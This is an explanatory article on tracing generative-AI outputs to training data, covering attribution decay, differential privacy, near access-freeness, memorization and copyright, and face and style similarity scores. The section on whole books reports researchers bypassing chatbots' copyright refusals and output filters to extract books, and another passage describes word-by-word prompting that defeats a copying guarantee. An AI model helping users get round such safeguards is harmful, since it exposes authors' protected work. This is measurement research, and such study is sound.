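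2. In a large training set, removing any one person's data changes the output very little.
3. So the output is attributable to no one person in the training set.

The experiments give good support to the claim that removing one person's data changes the ordinary outputs of these ensembles very little. The rule about what counts as attributable is instead a philosophical claim. Dai and Gifford take it from David Lewis, who in 1973 analysed causes by asking what would have happened without them.

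The rule has a familiar problem when either of two causes would be enough on its own, as with the two lighthouse photographers. Suppose Ines and Tom both paint foggy harbours in the same grey-green, and a model could learn the manner from either of them. If the model scores 1 when it can paint such a harbour and 0 when it can't, each artist's leave-one-out score is 0. The rule therefore attributes the harbour to neither artist, although a model trained on neither artist's work would not have painted it.

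Philosophers call this overdetermination. A standard example is two fires that merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. By the removal test, neither fire caused the damage, because the house would have burned down with either one removed.

The Shapley value, which averages what a contributor adds to every possible team, handles the case better and gives Ines and Tom 1/2 each. If more artists could each have taught the model the manner, the value falls in proportion, while the effect of removing one artist stays at 0:

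| Artists who would each be enough | Effect of removing one | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1/1,000 |

If there are 1,000 such artists, the harbour is a blend by any reasonable standard, but if there are only two, each has a serious claim to it. A small counterfactual radius doesn't distinguish these cases.

Changing a person's data can also reveal an influence that removing it does not. For example, if the model that is only a mean has two data points, both 10, removing one leaves the mean at 10, but changing one to 20 raises it to 15. Similarly, if Tom had painted his harbours in orange, the model might well paint some of its harbours orange, even though removing his grey-green ones made no difference.

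Overdetermination is not rare here. Dai and Gifford conjecture that attribution decay happens because the features that matter to a model are spread redundantly through its training set, so the remaining data makes up for whatever the researchers leave out. For the same reason, they expect that removing duplicate images could make outputs easier to attribute. If the conjecture is right, many pictures with small radii have causes that the removal test cannot detect.

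Removing several contributors together would help to tell the cases apart, but the 2024 study left such removals out of its analysis. The design also makes them awkward. In the example with four components, removing artists A and B means switching off components 1, 2 and 3, which also removes artist D, whose pictures went only to components 2 and 3.

Removing everything one artist made from a training set may not remove that artist's influence. In *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find* (2026), the artist and columnist Yavuz gives the example of a company removing David Hockney's *A Bigger Splash* and all his other work. Dai called such scenarios speculative but said the generator could still produce something like the painting if the set contained traces of it, such as parodies or other derivative images. The output would not depend on any file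 by Hockney, but his work would still influence it through other people's copies.

Dai also told Yavuz that if every artist withdrew at once, the model wouldn't exist. So anyone who thinks no individual is responsible for an output still has to explain what the artists are responsible for together. In the MIT article, Gifford suggests that outputs may "have nothing to do with any individual piece of training data", which is a stronger claim than the experiments support.

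### Where the result may not apply

Dai and Gifford limit their claim to attribution to a single unit. Estimating the influence of large groups remains possible, and they point out that most attribution methods get their good results by removing large amounts of influential data at once. They also accept that a generator with a vast training set can sometimes produce an attributable picture. Commercial-scale models trained on about a billion images have produced near-copies of particular ones, at a rate Dai and Gifford put at about one in a million.

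Prompts that name a person may be a more common exception. In their experiment with text prompts, Dai and Gifford trained ensembles on between 712 and 162,770 celebrity photographs, and their article reports the radii for a variety of prompts together. We can learn little from that average about a prompt such as "jason isbell". If a singer's recordings are the only training data paired with his name, removing them could leave the model with nothing to connect to the name, and the output would probably change a great deal.

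The ensemble may also understate one person's influence on an ordinary generator. In most of the ensembles, only half of the components trained on any given unit, and averaging their estimates with those of the other half dilutes anything peculiar to that unit. In an ordinary model, the same weights train on everything. However, switching off half the components can change the generated image for reasons unrelated to the missing data, which would make the radius too large.

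There is some evidence that the two approaches agree. The 2024 study trained ensembles and ordinary models on sets of 384 images, then compared the eight training images most similar to each generated picture with the eight whose removal changed it most. The two groups shared at least one image for 272 of 1,024 pictures with the ensemble and for 283 with ordinary retraining, against about 159 expected by chance. The ensembles' pictures were about as good as those from ordinary diffusion models, but blurrier when the ensembles had little training data. These results are reassuring about small models, but nobody has run the comparison on a commercial generator, and it is still unknown whether attribution decays in the same way in language models.

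Dai and Gifford suggest that a company could keep generating pictures until one has a radius below some limit, so that it offers only outputs that depend on no single unit. This check would screen out a picture that depended on one photograph but let through a picture that depended on Ines and Tom.

### Differential privacy

Dai and Gifford also describe attribution decay as a natural form of privacy, since a generated face often doesn't depend on any one person in the training set. But they measured a sample of pictures, and people worried about exposure want a guarantee that covers the rare pictures too. Differential privacy, which computer scientists introduced in 2006, provides such a guarantee for the training procedure.

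The definition compares two training sets, D and D′, that differ by at most one item. Training involves chance, so the same data can lead to different models. A training procedure T is differentially private if, for every such pair and every possible model p,

e^(−ε) Pr[T(D′) = p] ≤ Pr[T(D) = p] ≤ e^(ε) Pr[T(D′) = p]

The number ε sets the strength of the guarantee. With ε = 0.1, adding or removing one item can make any particular model at most about 10.5% more likely. With ε = 0, it makes no difference. Developers usually have to add randomness during training to provide this guarantee.

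The guarantee covers one item, but a person may have contributed many. For someone with 20 photographs, the inequality has to be applied 20 times, so the factor grows from e^ε to e^(20ε). With ε = 1, that is about 485 million, which is too large to give any meaningful protection. To protect a person, the developer has to define D and D′ as differing by everything that person contributed, just as a researcher has to choose the right unit for a removal test.

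Differential privacy handles Ines and Tom better than the counterfactual radius does, because its inequality must hold for every pair of training sets that differ by one artist, not only for pairs that include the actual training set. Suppose it protects all of each artist's work with ε = 0.1, and that a model trained without either of them paints a grey-green harbour once in a thousand attempts. Adding Ines can raise that rate by a factor of at most 1.105, and adding Tom can raise it by the same factor again, to about 1.22 in a thousand. Two artists are therefore too few to teach this model their style, but a thousand could, since the allowed factor would then be e^100. Differential privacy at the level of whole artists is close to a formal definition of a blend, because a feature can become common only if many people supply it.

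Differential privacy is also a very demanding standard. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) point out in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* that it limits what a model's weights may contain. A model whose weights held the entire training set would violate it completely, even if the model never produced anything close to a protected work. The researchers wanted a guarantee for copyright, which protects the particular expression in a work but not its ideas.

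### Near access-freeness

Their guarantee compares a model with one that had no access to the work. For each copyrighted work C, there is a "safe" model, which trained without C. In the simplest version, the developer removes every item that contains C and trains again. A model p is k-near access-free if, for every prompt x and every protected work C,

Δ( p(·|x) ‖ safe_C(·|x) ) ≤ k

The symbol Δ stands for a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. In the strictest version, it is the largest value, over all outputs y, of log₂ [p(y|x) / safe_C(y|x)], so k counts bits. It follows that

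p(copy of C | x) ≤ 2^k × safe_C(copy of C | x)

If a model without access to the work would reproduce it by luck once in a trillion attempts, and k is 10, the actual model will reproduce it at most about once in a billion attempts.

Vyas and colleagues also show how to build such a model. The developer splits the training data into two halves, so that each protected work is in only one of them, and trains a model on each. For each output, the combined model takes the smaller of the two models' probabilities, then rescales these values so that they add up to 1. Suppose the first model has memorized a photograph and reproduces it 40% of the time, while the second, which wasn't trained on it, produces it 0.1% of the time. Otherwise, both models produce the same few pictures, which make up 60% of the first model's outputs and 99.9% of the second's. The smaller values are 0.1% and 60%, so after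 rescaling the photograph appears about 0.17% of the time. Rescaling multiplies each value by about 1.66, or 2^0.73, so k is about 0.73 bits for this prompt.

They tested a related method on CIFAR-10, after adding many copies of two images to the collection. An ordinary model reproduced both images, and each half-model reproduced the one in its own half. The combined model was protected against reproducing either. The protection disappears if copies of the same work end up in both halves, because both models can then memorize it. This is the Hockney problem, and finding every parody and thumbnail of a painting is much harder than finding the original file.

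Dai and Gifford's ensemble resembles this construction because it also combines models that trained on a picture with models that did not. It averages their estimates instead of taking the smaller probability, but it may well suppress memorized pictures in a similar way. This is another reason to be cautious about applying its radii to ordinary generators.

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can satisfy near access-freeness and still enable a user to copy a work word for word. The guarantee covers a single prompt that is independent of the training data, but users can send many. Suppose a model without access to a novel would guess each next word with probability 1/1,024. With k = 10, the actual model may be up to 2^10 = 1,024 times as likely to give that word, which makes it certain. A user who asks for one word at a time, adding each answer to the next prompt,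 can collect the whole novel even though every answer meets the standard.

The same paper shows that one prompt can be enough if the user derives it from the work's ideas. A reader who describes a novel's plot takes nothing that copyright protects, but the description is not independent of the novel, so the guarantee doesn't cover the model's output. Vyas and colleagues foresaw a milder version of the problem. If a user pastes a whole text into the prompt and asks the safe model to print it, the model will, and the definition allows this, which they compare to pasting the text into a word processor.

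Near access-freeness can also rule out copying that copyright law allows. The definition sets aside fair use, so it would treat a lawful quotation in a review the same way as piracy. Courts would have to decide how many bits are too many and what counts as having no access, and the answers could differ between a poem and a photograph.

For a singer, the larger difficulty is that the guarantee protects each work separately. If she has 150 recordings, a model could stay close to the safe version for each one and still sing in her voice, because it could learn her voice from the other 149. Protecting her would require treating all her recordings as one unit, and even that would not help if imitators' recordings stayed in the training set.

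### Credit in degrees

Dai and Gifford note that attribution decay would vanish if researchers treated the entire training set as a single unit, since every output depends on the whole set. They think any more useful grouping would have to be larger than one person or one artist, which raises the question of how the group's members should share the credit. Khosrowi, Finn and Clark (2024), in *Engaging the many-hands problem of generative-AI outputs*, think it is usually a mistake to look for "the creator" of an AI output. In their view, the output is made by a collective that can include the user, the people whose work went into the training data and even the AI system, and each member deserves credit in proportion to its contribution.

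They judge contributions by several features, all of which come in degrees: whether the output would have been different without the contribution (the removal test), control over the result, originality, time and effort, leadership, independence, and how directly the contribution led to the output. No single feature is necessary or sufficient for a claim, so an artist whose removal changes nothing can still have one.

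Their main example is Jamal, an imaginary digital artist who spent years developing a distinctive style that a generator can now imitate. They say his work is highly relevant because a model retrained without it could not reproduce the style. Attribution decay gives a reason to doubt this. If Jamal is popular, the training set probably also contains work by his imitators, and the model could learn the style from them. If the removal test were the only test, he would lose his claim because so many people had copied him.

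The other features still support Jamal's claim. The style was original to him and took years of effort. He also has some control over the output, in the sense that if his palette had been warmer, the generator's imitations would have been warmer too. This is the same test as changing Tom's harbours from grey-green to orange. Khosrowi and colleagues conclude that Jamal is a co-creator, though a distant one, because his contribution reaches the output only through the generator. They think that even a weak claim could entitle him to acknowledgement or to a say in whether a company uses his work.

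If Tom learned his way of depicting fog from Ines, the two also differ in originality. The Shapley value still gives them half each, because it is calculated from the finished training set and doesn't account for how the pictures in it came about.

At the other extreme is Jimmy, who posted 27 pictures of his cat. Nothing about them is distinctive, and they make no recognisable difference to any generated cat. Khosrowi and colleagues think that credit matters little in such cases. A copywriter who asks a chatbot for headlines for a Mexican restaurant gets lines much like those on many other restaurants' websites, and no single author has much claim to credit for them.

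Their framework explains why a claim exists better than it measures the claim's size. It doesn't assign weights to the features or set a threshold for counting as a creator, and they say it is not a practical recipe for dividing credit. Two people who agreed on every fact about Jamal could still disagree about whether he should get a tenth of a fee or a thousandth.

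## When a model repeats a specific item from its training data

Jamal's share of the credit is hard to determine because the generator may have learned his style from many people's pictures. The source of a near-exact copy of one photograph is easier to identify. If an output closely matches one training item and nothing else in the collection, the match is strong evidence that the output came from that item, even without training a second model. Researchers measure this kind of copying in several ways, and one measure can classify an item as copied when another does not.

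### Measuring repetition in text

An output counts as verbatim extraction if it matches training text word for word, however the researcher obtained it. In *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright*, Carlini (2025) recalls an early example from 2020, when his team studied GPT-2, a small OpenAI language model. They gave the model no meaningful prompt, checked 1,800 candidate passages by hand, and found that 600 were memorized.

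Most published rates come from a more controlled test, extraction given the true prefix. The researcher takes 100 tokens from a training document and gives the model the first 50. The model then generates a continuation by choosing the most probable token at each step, which is called greedy decoding. If the next 50 tokens, about 38 words, are identical to the original, the passage counts as extracted.

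Chat services usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can lead to different continuations. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore proposed measuring the chance that the model produces the whole passage exactly:

p = Pr(z₅₁ | z₁…z₅₀) × Pr(z₅₂ | z₁…z₅₁) × … × Pr(z₁₀₀ | z₁…z₉₉)

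Here z₁ to z₅₀ are the prompt and z₅₁ to z₁₀₀ are the rest of the real passage. Because the probabilities of those last 50 tokens are multiplied, a model that gave each correct token a probability of 90% would produce the rest of the passage only about 0.5% of the time.

In one example, the model matched the first 36 tokens of the original under greedy decoding. The correct 37th token was only the second most probable, so greedy decoding chose another and the output diverged from the original. With random sampling, the same model produced the exact passage 16.2% of the time, so a user would need about six attempts on average to get a copy. The chance of at least one copy in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance per attempt, so 17 attempts would give a 95% chance.

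A passage can also come back with a word or two changed. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, add up the probabilities of all continuations that are within a few edits of the original. They can't check every one, because more than a trillion continuations differ from a 50-token passage in at most two places. Instead they follow about 20 of the most probable candidates at each step, which gives a figure that the true probability cannot be below. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby* and Llama 1 13B, a model from Meta, the measures disagree:

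| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, exact match required | Not extracted |
| Greedy decoding, small changes allowed | Extracted |
| Probability of the exact passage | 14.3% |
| Probability of the exact passage or a near copy | At least 35.8% |

The standard test alone would miss the model's memorization of a passage that it reproduces, within a few words, more than a third of the time. In a sample of Wikipedia text, researchers could extract 1.42% of passages from another model, OLMo 2 32B, when they counted only exact copies, and 2.57% when they also counted near copies.

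### Measuring the distance between pictures

Two copies of a picture rarely agree on every pixel, so researchers who study images need a measure of distance. Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, used

d(a, b) = √( Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² / n )

where aᵢ and bᵢ are matching pixel values in the two pictures and n is the number of values. If every value differs by 0.1, the distance is 0.1. Saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG file changes it by about 0.02 on average. For large pictures, they counted anything within 0.15 of a training image as a near-duplicate.

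This distance is misleading for the tiny photographs in CIFAR-10. When the team looked for pairs closer than 0.05, nearly all the matches were plain blue skies or green landscapes, which are close to one another even when neither is a copy. The team therefore divided the distance to the nearest training image by half the average distance to the 50 nearest training images.

One generated picture, with a blue sky, was 0.06 from its nearest training image and about as far from many others. Another was 0.07 from its nearest, but more than 0.2 from almost all the rest. The sky picture is the closer match by plain distance, but only the other picture was a copy. If the average distances are about 0.06 and 0.2, the relative scores are 2 for the sky picture and 0.7 for the copy, where a lower score means a closer match.

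### Comparing models with and without the item

Counterfactual memorization measures how much better a model does on an item for having trained on it:

mem(x) = average score on x of models trained with x − average score on x of models trained without x

The averages are over many models, each trained on a different random selection of the data. This is the leave-one-out test, where the item removed from training is also the item tested.

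An item's counterfactual memorization can be very different from how easily it can be extracted. Suppose a web page quotes a famous verse of the King James Bible, and a model trained on that page completes the verse correctly 99% of the time. Models trained without the page do just as well, because thousands of other pages quote the verse. The verse is almost always extractable, but the page's counterfactual memorization is zero. The reverse could happen with a stranger's diary entry. Training on the entry might raise the probability of its exact wording from one in 10⁴⁰ to one in a billion. That is a huge gain on the logarithmic scale used in training, but hardly any user would ever see the entry.

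Carlini and colleagues similarly found that training left detectable traces of far more photographs than the models reproduced. They trained 16 diffusion models on random halves of CIFAR-10 and compared the loss on each photograph between models that had trained on it and models that had not. This let them identify 71% of the photographs in a model's training set while wrongly flagging only 1% of the others. But when they generated about a million pictures, they recovered copies of only 1,280 photographs, around 2.5% of the collection.

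### Photographs that came back out

In 2022 Somepalli and colleagues showed that diffusion models could reproduce training images in ordinary use. They mainly looked for similar content, which Carlini and colleagues call "style copying". In their 2023 study, Carlini and colleagues looked only for near-exact copies, in a version of Stable Diffusion trained on 160 million images.

The team picked the 350,000 training images with the most near-duplicates and used their captions as prompts. For each caption, they generated 500 pictures from different random noise, 175 million in all. Normally the 500 pictures would vary, so if at least ten were almost identical, the researchers suspected a memorized image. They compared these candidates with the training images and confirmed 94 copies within the 0.15 limit. They then inspected the 1,000 strongest candidates by eye and found 13 more, for a total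 of 107.

The best-known recovered image is a portrait of Ann Graham Lotz, an American evangelist. Prompted with only her name, the model returned a slightly grainy version of the photograph on her Wikipedia page, at a distance of 0.031 from the original. Of the recovered images, 58% were photographs with a recognisable person as the main subject, and most of the rest were products for sale, logos and posters.

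Most of the recovered images had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training set. Training on each extra copy adjusts the weights further towards reproducing the same picture. Surprisingly few copies are needed, since a hundred images are less than one in a million of Stable Diffusion's training data. However, the team searched only among heavily duplicated images, which partly explains the high duplicate counts.

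The researchers also tried to extract images that had no duplicates in the training data, choosing those least like the rest. They recovered none of 10,000 from Stable Diffusion and three of 500 from Imagen, a larger Google model with a smaller training set. Imagen also reproduced 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated images in its training set. Duplication therefore makes copying much more likely, but a model can reproduce an image it was trained on only once if the image is unusual enough.

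These figures describe generators from 2022. Carlini wrote in 2025 that Stable Diffusion was small by 2025 standards and that bigger models might memorize more. Imagen's higher rate is consistent with this, though it was also trained for longer.

### What the counts cannot prove in court

Lawyers on both sides of copyright cases have cited these results, and Carlini objects to much of what they infer from them. In one filing, a defendant's lawyers argued that only 109 of 175 million generated images were copies or near-copies (the published count is 107). Carlini replies that the 175 million images came from running 350,000 prompts 500 times each, so the count should be divided by 350,000. That changes the rate from about one in 1.6 million to about one in 3,200. Dai and Gifford's rate of one in a million for near-copies is close to the lawyers' rate and needs the same caution.

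Carlini also cautions against relying on the higher rate, because the team chose images that a model was likely to have memorized, which makes the rate too high for an ordinary image. They also looked for private information such as faces and used a strict definition of a copy, so a study of paintings might have found many more copies. They aimed to show that a leak was possible in the worst case, and every total they report is a lower bound.

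The 600 memorized passages reported for GPT-2 are only the ones the team confirmed before it stopped checking, not the total the model memorized. In later work on ChatGPT, most of the recovered text was boilerplate found all over the internet. This finding is alarming for a hospital that wants to train on patient records, but it would be of little use in a novelist's lawsuit.

The one conclusion relevant to copyright that Carlini draws from the papers is that models sometimes output their training data. This refutes the claim that a model can't reproduce anything, but it does little to help a particular plaintiff. Getty Images, a photo agency, cited the 2023 study in its case, although the study had found no Getty pictures among the copies. Carlini advises lawyers to collect evidence about the works and the model in dispute.

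### Whole books

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, collected evidence of that kind for 200 books and 14 models with downloadable weights. They moved a 100-token window through each book ten characters at a time, and at every position calculated the probability that the model would complete the second half of the window from the first. Their summary figure is

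coverage(τ) = share of the book's characters that lie in some passage with p ≥ τ

The threshold τ is the lowest probability that counts. Results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who was among the authors suing Meta, were far apart:

| Model | Book | Coverage at 1% | Coverage at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 43.26% |
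| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.08% |

All three models had trained on both books. At the lowest threshold the team accepted, 0.1%, Llama 3.1 70B covered about 96% of *Harry Potter*. The average over randomly chosen passages from the whole collection was about 0.6%, but this doesn't show how much memorization varied between books. Most of the 200 books were barely memorized by any model. *The Alchemist* was in between, at 49.1% for Llama 3.1 70B and under 6% for two models of similar size from other companies.

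The researchers had suspected that popular books would do worse because excerpts from them are all over the web. In support of this, the seven largest models all memorized the same two passages of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, both of which contain widely quoted lines. A model can therefore repeat a paragraph of a novel without having trained on the novel itself.

The coverage test supplies about half the text as prompts, so coverage does not mean that a reader could extract the book from the model. To check whether this was possible, the team gave Llama 3.1 70B only the opening words of *Harry Potter* and let it continue from its own output. It generated a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages, with a similarity of 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The team describes this as an extreme case.

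Commercial services add safeguards against reproducing copyrighted text. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover 13 books from four of these services. They scored each attempt as

share recovered = m / |B|

where |B| is the book's length in words and m is the number of words that came back in order, in near-verbatim runs of at least 100. For *Harry Potter* the shares were 95.8% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Claude also produced more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Most attempts recovered 10% or less, and one of the 13 books, *The Duchess War*, could not be started on any of the four.

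Claude and GPT-4.1 would not start a book until the researchers bypassed their safeguards. Gemini and Grok complied with the opening request, but in early tests a guardrail against reciting copyrighted text stopped Gemini partway, and the researchers had to bypass that too. They also used different settings for each service, partly to avoid its output filters, and mostly reported the best run, so the percentages can't be used to rank the models. Even 4.0% of *Harry Potter* is about 3,200 words. GPT-4.1 refused to continue past the end of the first chapter, so its result doesn't show how much more of the book its weights could reproduce.

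### The copy inside the model

Cooper and Grimmelmann distinguish memorization, a state of the model's weights that arises during training, from the copying it makes possible in outputs. They call any near-exact copy in an output "regurgitation", and use "extraction" when the user was trying to get one. On their view, a company that blocks such outputs has prevented regurgitation, but its model has still memorized the work.

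They argue that the New York Times passages GPT-4 produced must have come from its weights, because the passages were not in the prompts and chance is far too unlikely an explanation. They also showed that repetition on request is no evidence of memorization. When they asked ChatGPT to repeat the opening lines of *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, and then a parody about a diner that they had just made up, it repeated both equally well.

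American copyright law defines a copy as an object from which someone can perceive or reproduce the work. A film moved from a disc to a computer drive is still a copy, even in a new format at lower resolution. Cooper and Grimmelmann conclude that a model is likewise a copy of whatever it has memorized, even if nobody can point to the weights that hold it. They compare the model to the papyrus scrolls that Vesuvius buried, which still held their texts during the centuries when nobody could read them.

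Longer prompts helped Llama 3.1 70B retrieve text it had memorized, but not text it hadn't. With a 50-token prompt, the model covers about 12.5% of *Beloved*, and with 800 tokens nearly 80%. When Cooper and colleagues ran the same test on a novel published after the model's training ended, coverage stayed at zero for every prompt length, apart from the copyright notice. This answers the objection that long prompts explain much of the copying, and it makes the argument convincing for *Harry Potter* and Llama. The argument is harder to apply to a passage that appears once in a thousand attempts, because the law has no agreed probability at which a work becomes reproducible.

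A model that is a copy in this sense is not necessarily unlawful. The memorized text might be in the public domain, or using it might be fair use. A German court has held that a model can itself infringe, but that ruling was under appeal in early 2026.

*The Access–Similarity Lens*, by Saha, Huang and colleagues, turns the idea into two tests that a copyright owner would have to pass. To show access, the owner must be able to distinguish a model trained on the work from one that was not, with few false accusations. To show similarity, the owner must be able to reconstruct something close to the work from the model. The access test is close to counterfactual memorization, except that it removes everything in the training set that shares the work's protected expression. It would remove a hundred copies of one photograph together, provided all of them could be found.

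### Copying a work and copying a person

Repeating a specific training item is the clearest case of copying one source, because redundancy in the training data doesn't dilute that source's role as it does with a shared style. When Ines and Tom both paint grey-green fog, the model could have learned the manner from either of them. With a hundred copies of one portrait, removing any single file may also change nothing, as attribution decay would predict, but every copy came from the same photographer.

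Memorization is still a poor test of whether an output copies a person. Suppose a model reproduces one of the retired botanist's unsigned liverwort drawings line for line. The model has memorized the drawing, but nobody looking at the output would think of her. Much of what models repeat, such as copyright notices and product photographs, has no recognisable author.

The portrait of Ann Graham Lotz involves two people, Lotz and the photographer. Cooper and Grimmelmann point out that the photographer's copyright covers choices such as lighting and framing, but not the shape of her face or her hairstyle. A near-duplicate score can't separate her features from the photographer's choices, because it measures the distance between whole pictures. If the model had drawn her from a new angle in different light, the score would no longer indicate a copy, but she would be just as recognisable.

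The measure can miss text in the same way. When Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract *A Game of Thrones* from GPT-4.1, they recovered exactly 0% of the book. But the model wrote a scene that readers of George R. R. Martin would immediately recognize as set in his world, in which the character Ser Waymar faces the Others, who carry thin, shimmering swords.

Carlini and colleagues also asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama and got a recognisable picture of him. The four closest training images were all more than 0.3 away, twice the limit for a copy, so by their definition the model had not repeated a training image.

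## When people recognise a particular person in the output

Anyone who knows Barack Obama's face could name him from Stable Diffusion's picture. Whether a person is recognisable depends on the audience as well as the output. The librarian's neighbours recognise her on the clinic's leaflet, while patients in another city see only a smiling woman. Anyone who claims that a person is identifiable therefore has to specify what the audience knows and what tools it has. With a face-search engine, for example, people who have never met the librarian could find her.

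What listeners have been told also matters, so a fair test of "Paper Bell" would play it without revealing the prompt and ask them to choose among five singers. If they all guessed, about 20 in 100 would pick Isbell. If 60 picked him over four similar Americana singers, that would suggest they recognised Isbell himself, but if the other four were opera singers, those 60 may have recognised only the genre.

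Researchers can't run a listening test on thousands of outputs, so they use automatic scores as a stand-in for the audience.

### Faces, voices and the cut-off

A face-verification program turns each face into an embedding. Its developers train it on photographs of many people so that the embeddings of one person's face are close together whatever the light or pose. If the similarity of two faces is above a cut-off, the program treats them as the same person. Speaker verification works the same way with voice recordings. Developers mostly build those systems for speech, so they need separate testing on singing over guitar and drums.

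In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) set a face-similarity cut-off by comparing celebrity photographs they checked by hand. The lowest average similarity between photographs of the same person was 0.56, and the highest between different people was 0.36. They chose the midpoint, 0.46, which made no mistakes on those photographs.

The two groups usually overlap in a larger and messier collection, so any cut-off causes errors. A cut-off that wrongly matches one pair of strangers in 10,000 poses little risk when someone compares one generated face with one complainant. But if a company uses it to compare each generated face with a register of a million people, it should expect about 100 false matches per face. A higher cut-off would reduce false matches but miss more real likenesses, and the people in those pictures would suffer the consequences.

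Lookalikes make it harder to judge whether a generated picture shows a particular individual. *Finer-Personalization Rank* (2025) replaces the comparison of two pictures with a search through a gallery of visually similar individuals. Under this stricter test, pictures from popular tools for generating a chosen subject differed substantially from the individual.

The face scores also match people's judgements better for some groups than for others. In *NAMESAKES*, Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) asked online workers to rate how closely generated pictures of 100 celebrities resembled real photographs. The correlation between their ratings and the face scores was 0.56 overall, but 0.74 for White celebrities, 0.44 for Black celebrities and 0.36 for Asian celebrities. It was also lower for women than for men. A company that relied on one cut-off score could protect some groups much less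 well than others.

### Scores for artistic style

The most widely used style score comes from the Contrastive Style Descriptor, or CSD. Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models*, trained it on 511,921 web images whose captions mention an artist, a medium or a movement. Training pulls together the embeddings of images that share any such tag, and of flipped or rotated versions of the same image. It doesn't use blurring or colour changes, because those would alter the style.

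On a collection of works by 1,119 artists, CSD's closest match was by the right artist 64.6% of the time, against a chance rate of 0.09%. Many of the errors mixed up artists such as Monet, Sisley and Loiseau, who all painted Impressionist landscapes. Thirty people without art training did worse than most of the embeddings at picking which of four pictures was by the same artist as a fifth. A general audience is therefore a weak judge of style, but an artist's own collectors might give quite different answers.

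A cut-off for CSD scores means little unless the reader knows how it was set. Somepalli and colleagues looked through generated pictures for 96 artists and suggested that a score below 0.5 indicates that the artist's style is absent, while one above 0.8 strongly indicates that it is present. Their scores compare a picture with the average embedding of the artist's works. Verma and colleagues used the same descriptor to compare individual pictures, and their cut-offs were 0.278 for classical artists and 0.288 for modern ones.

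A single cut-off for all artists also assumes that a high score points to one artist in particular. Frochte (2026), in *When Style Similarity Scores Fail*, tests this on real works:

gap = median similarity among the artist's own works − median similarity to the closest rival's works

Works by the Japanese painter Kawanabe Kyōsai typically have a similarity of 0.449 to one another and 0.534 to works by Tōshūsai Sharaku, a gap of −0.085. The gap was negative for 20 of 89 artists, partly because CSD similarity reflects technique as well as artist. Two works by the same artist had an average similarity of 0.496 if they used the same technique and 0.366 if they didn't.

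Frochte then had four image generators from 2026 imitate four artists with large positive gaps and four with negative ones. The intended artist ranked first for 88 of 95 pictures in the first group and 1 of 92 in the second. The artists' own paintings and prints gave similar results, with 23 of 24 in the first group and 2 of 24 in the second. A low rank for an artist with a negative gap is therefore no evidence that the generator failed to imitate them. For example, a specialist might recognise Gustave Doré in a picture that CSD places closest to Goya.

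### Whose writing is it?

Authorship attribution measures habits that writers rarely control. In the 1960s the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace studied the *Federalist Papers*, including essays that either Alexander Hamilton or James Madison could have written. Hamilton used "upon" about three times in a thousand words and Madison about 0.2 times. If the word occurs at random at those rates, a 2,000-word essay without it is about 270 times as likely under Madison's rate as under Hamilton's. For a 450-word excerpt the ratio is only about 3.5, so a program needs to count many different words like this, or have much more text, to tell two writers apart.

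Readers often recognise an author by clues other than how often small words appear. The scene GPT-4.1 wrote about Ser Waymar and the Others is recognisable because of its characters, and would be even if its rates of small words were nothing like George R. R. Martin's. An excerpt could also match a novelist's rates closely without reminding anyone of her books.

### How many pictures imitation takes

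The imitation threshold is the number of training images of a person or artist above which a model can recognisably imitate them when given their name. Measuring it directly would require training many models, each with a different number of images of one person. Verma and colleagues estimate that this could cost $10 million for a single person or artist, so they instead compared different people within one trained model.

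They chose 400 names in each of four groups: celebrities, politicians, classical artists and modern artists. For each name, they searched the captions of the training collection and used an embedding to discard images that did not show the person or were not by the artist. They needed this check because only about 60% of the images whose captions mentioned a name passed it. They then generated 1,000 pictures per name, using 200 random starting points for each of five prompts. The imitation score is the average similarity between these pictures and the ten training images closest to them. Using only ten avoids penalising a model that has learned Samuel L. Jackson's face at one age but not at every age.

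Finally, they sorted the names by number of training images and looked for a jump in the scores, using a standard change-point algorithm called PELT. The principle is easy to see with six scores: 0.02, 0.01, 0.03, 0.30, 0.28 and 0.32. A single average for all six leaves a total squared error of 0.119. Separate averages for the first three and the last three leave 0.001, so the algorithm puts a change between the third and fourth. It charges a penalty for each extra change, so that it does not split the list at every small wobble. The first change point is the threshold:

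| Model | Training collection | Celebrities | Politicians | Classical artists | Modern artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 | 2.3 billion images | 364 | 234 | 112 | 198 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 5.85 billion images | 527 | 369 | 185 | 241 |

The paper's abstract gives the range as 200 to 600 images, and its conclusion says the models cannot imitate anything that appears fewer than 200 times. But three of the eight figures in the table are below 200. For an artist with 150 classical paintings in the collection, the table's figure of 112 is a better guide than 200.

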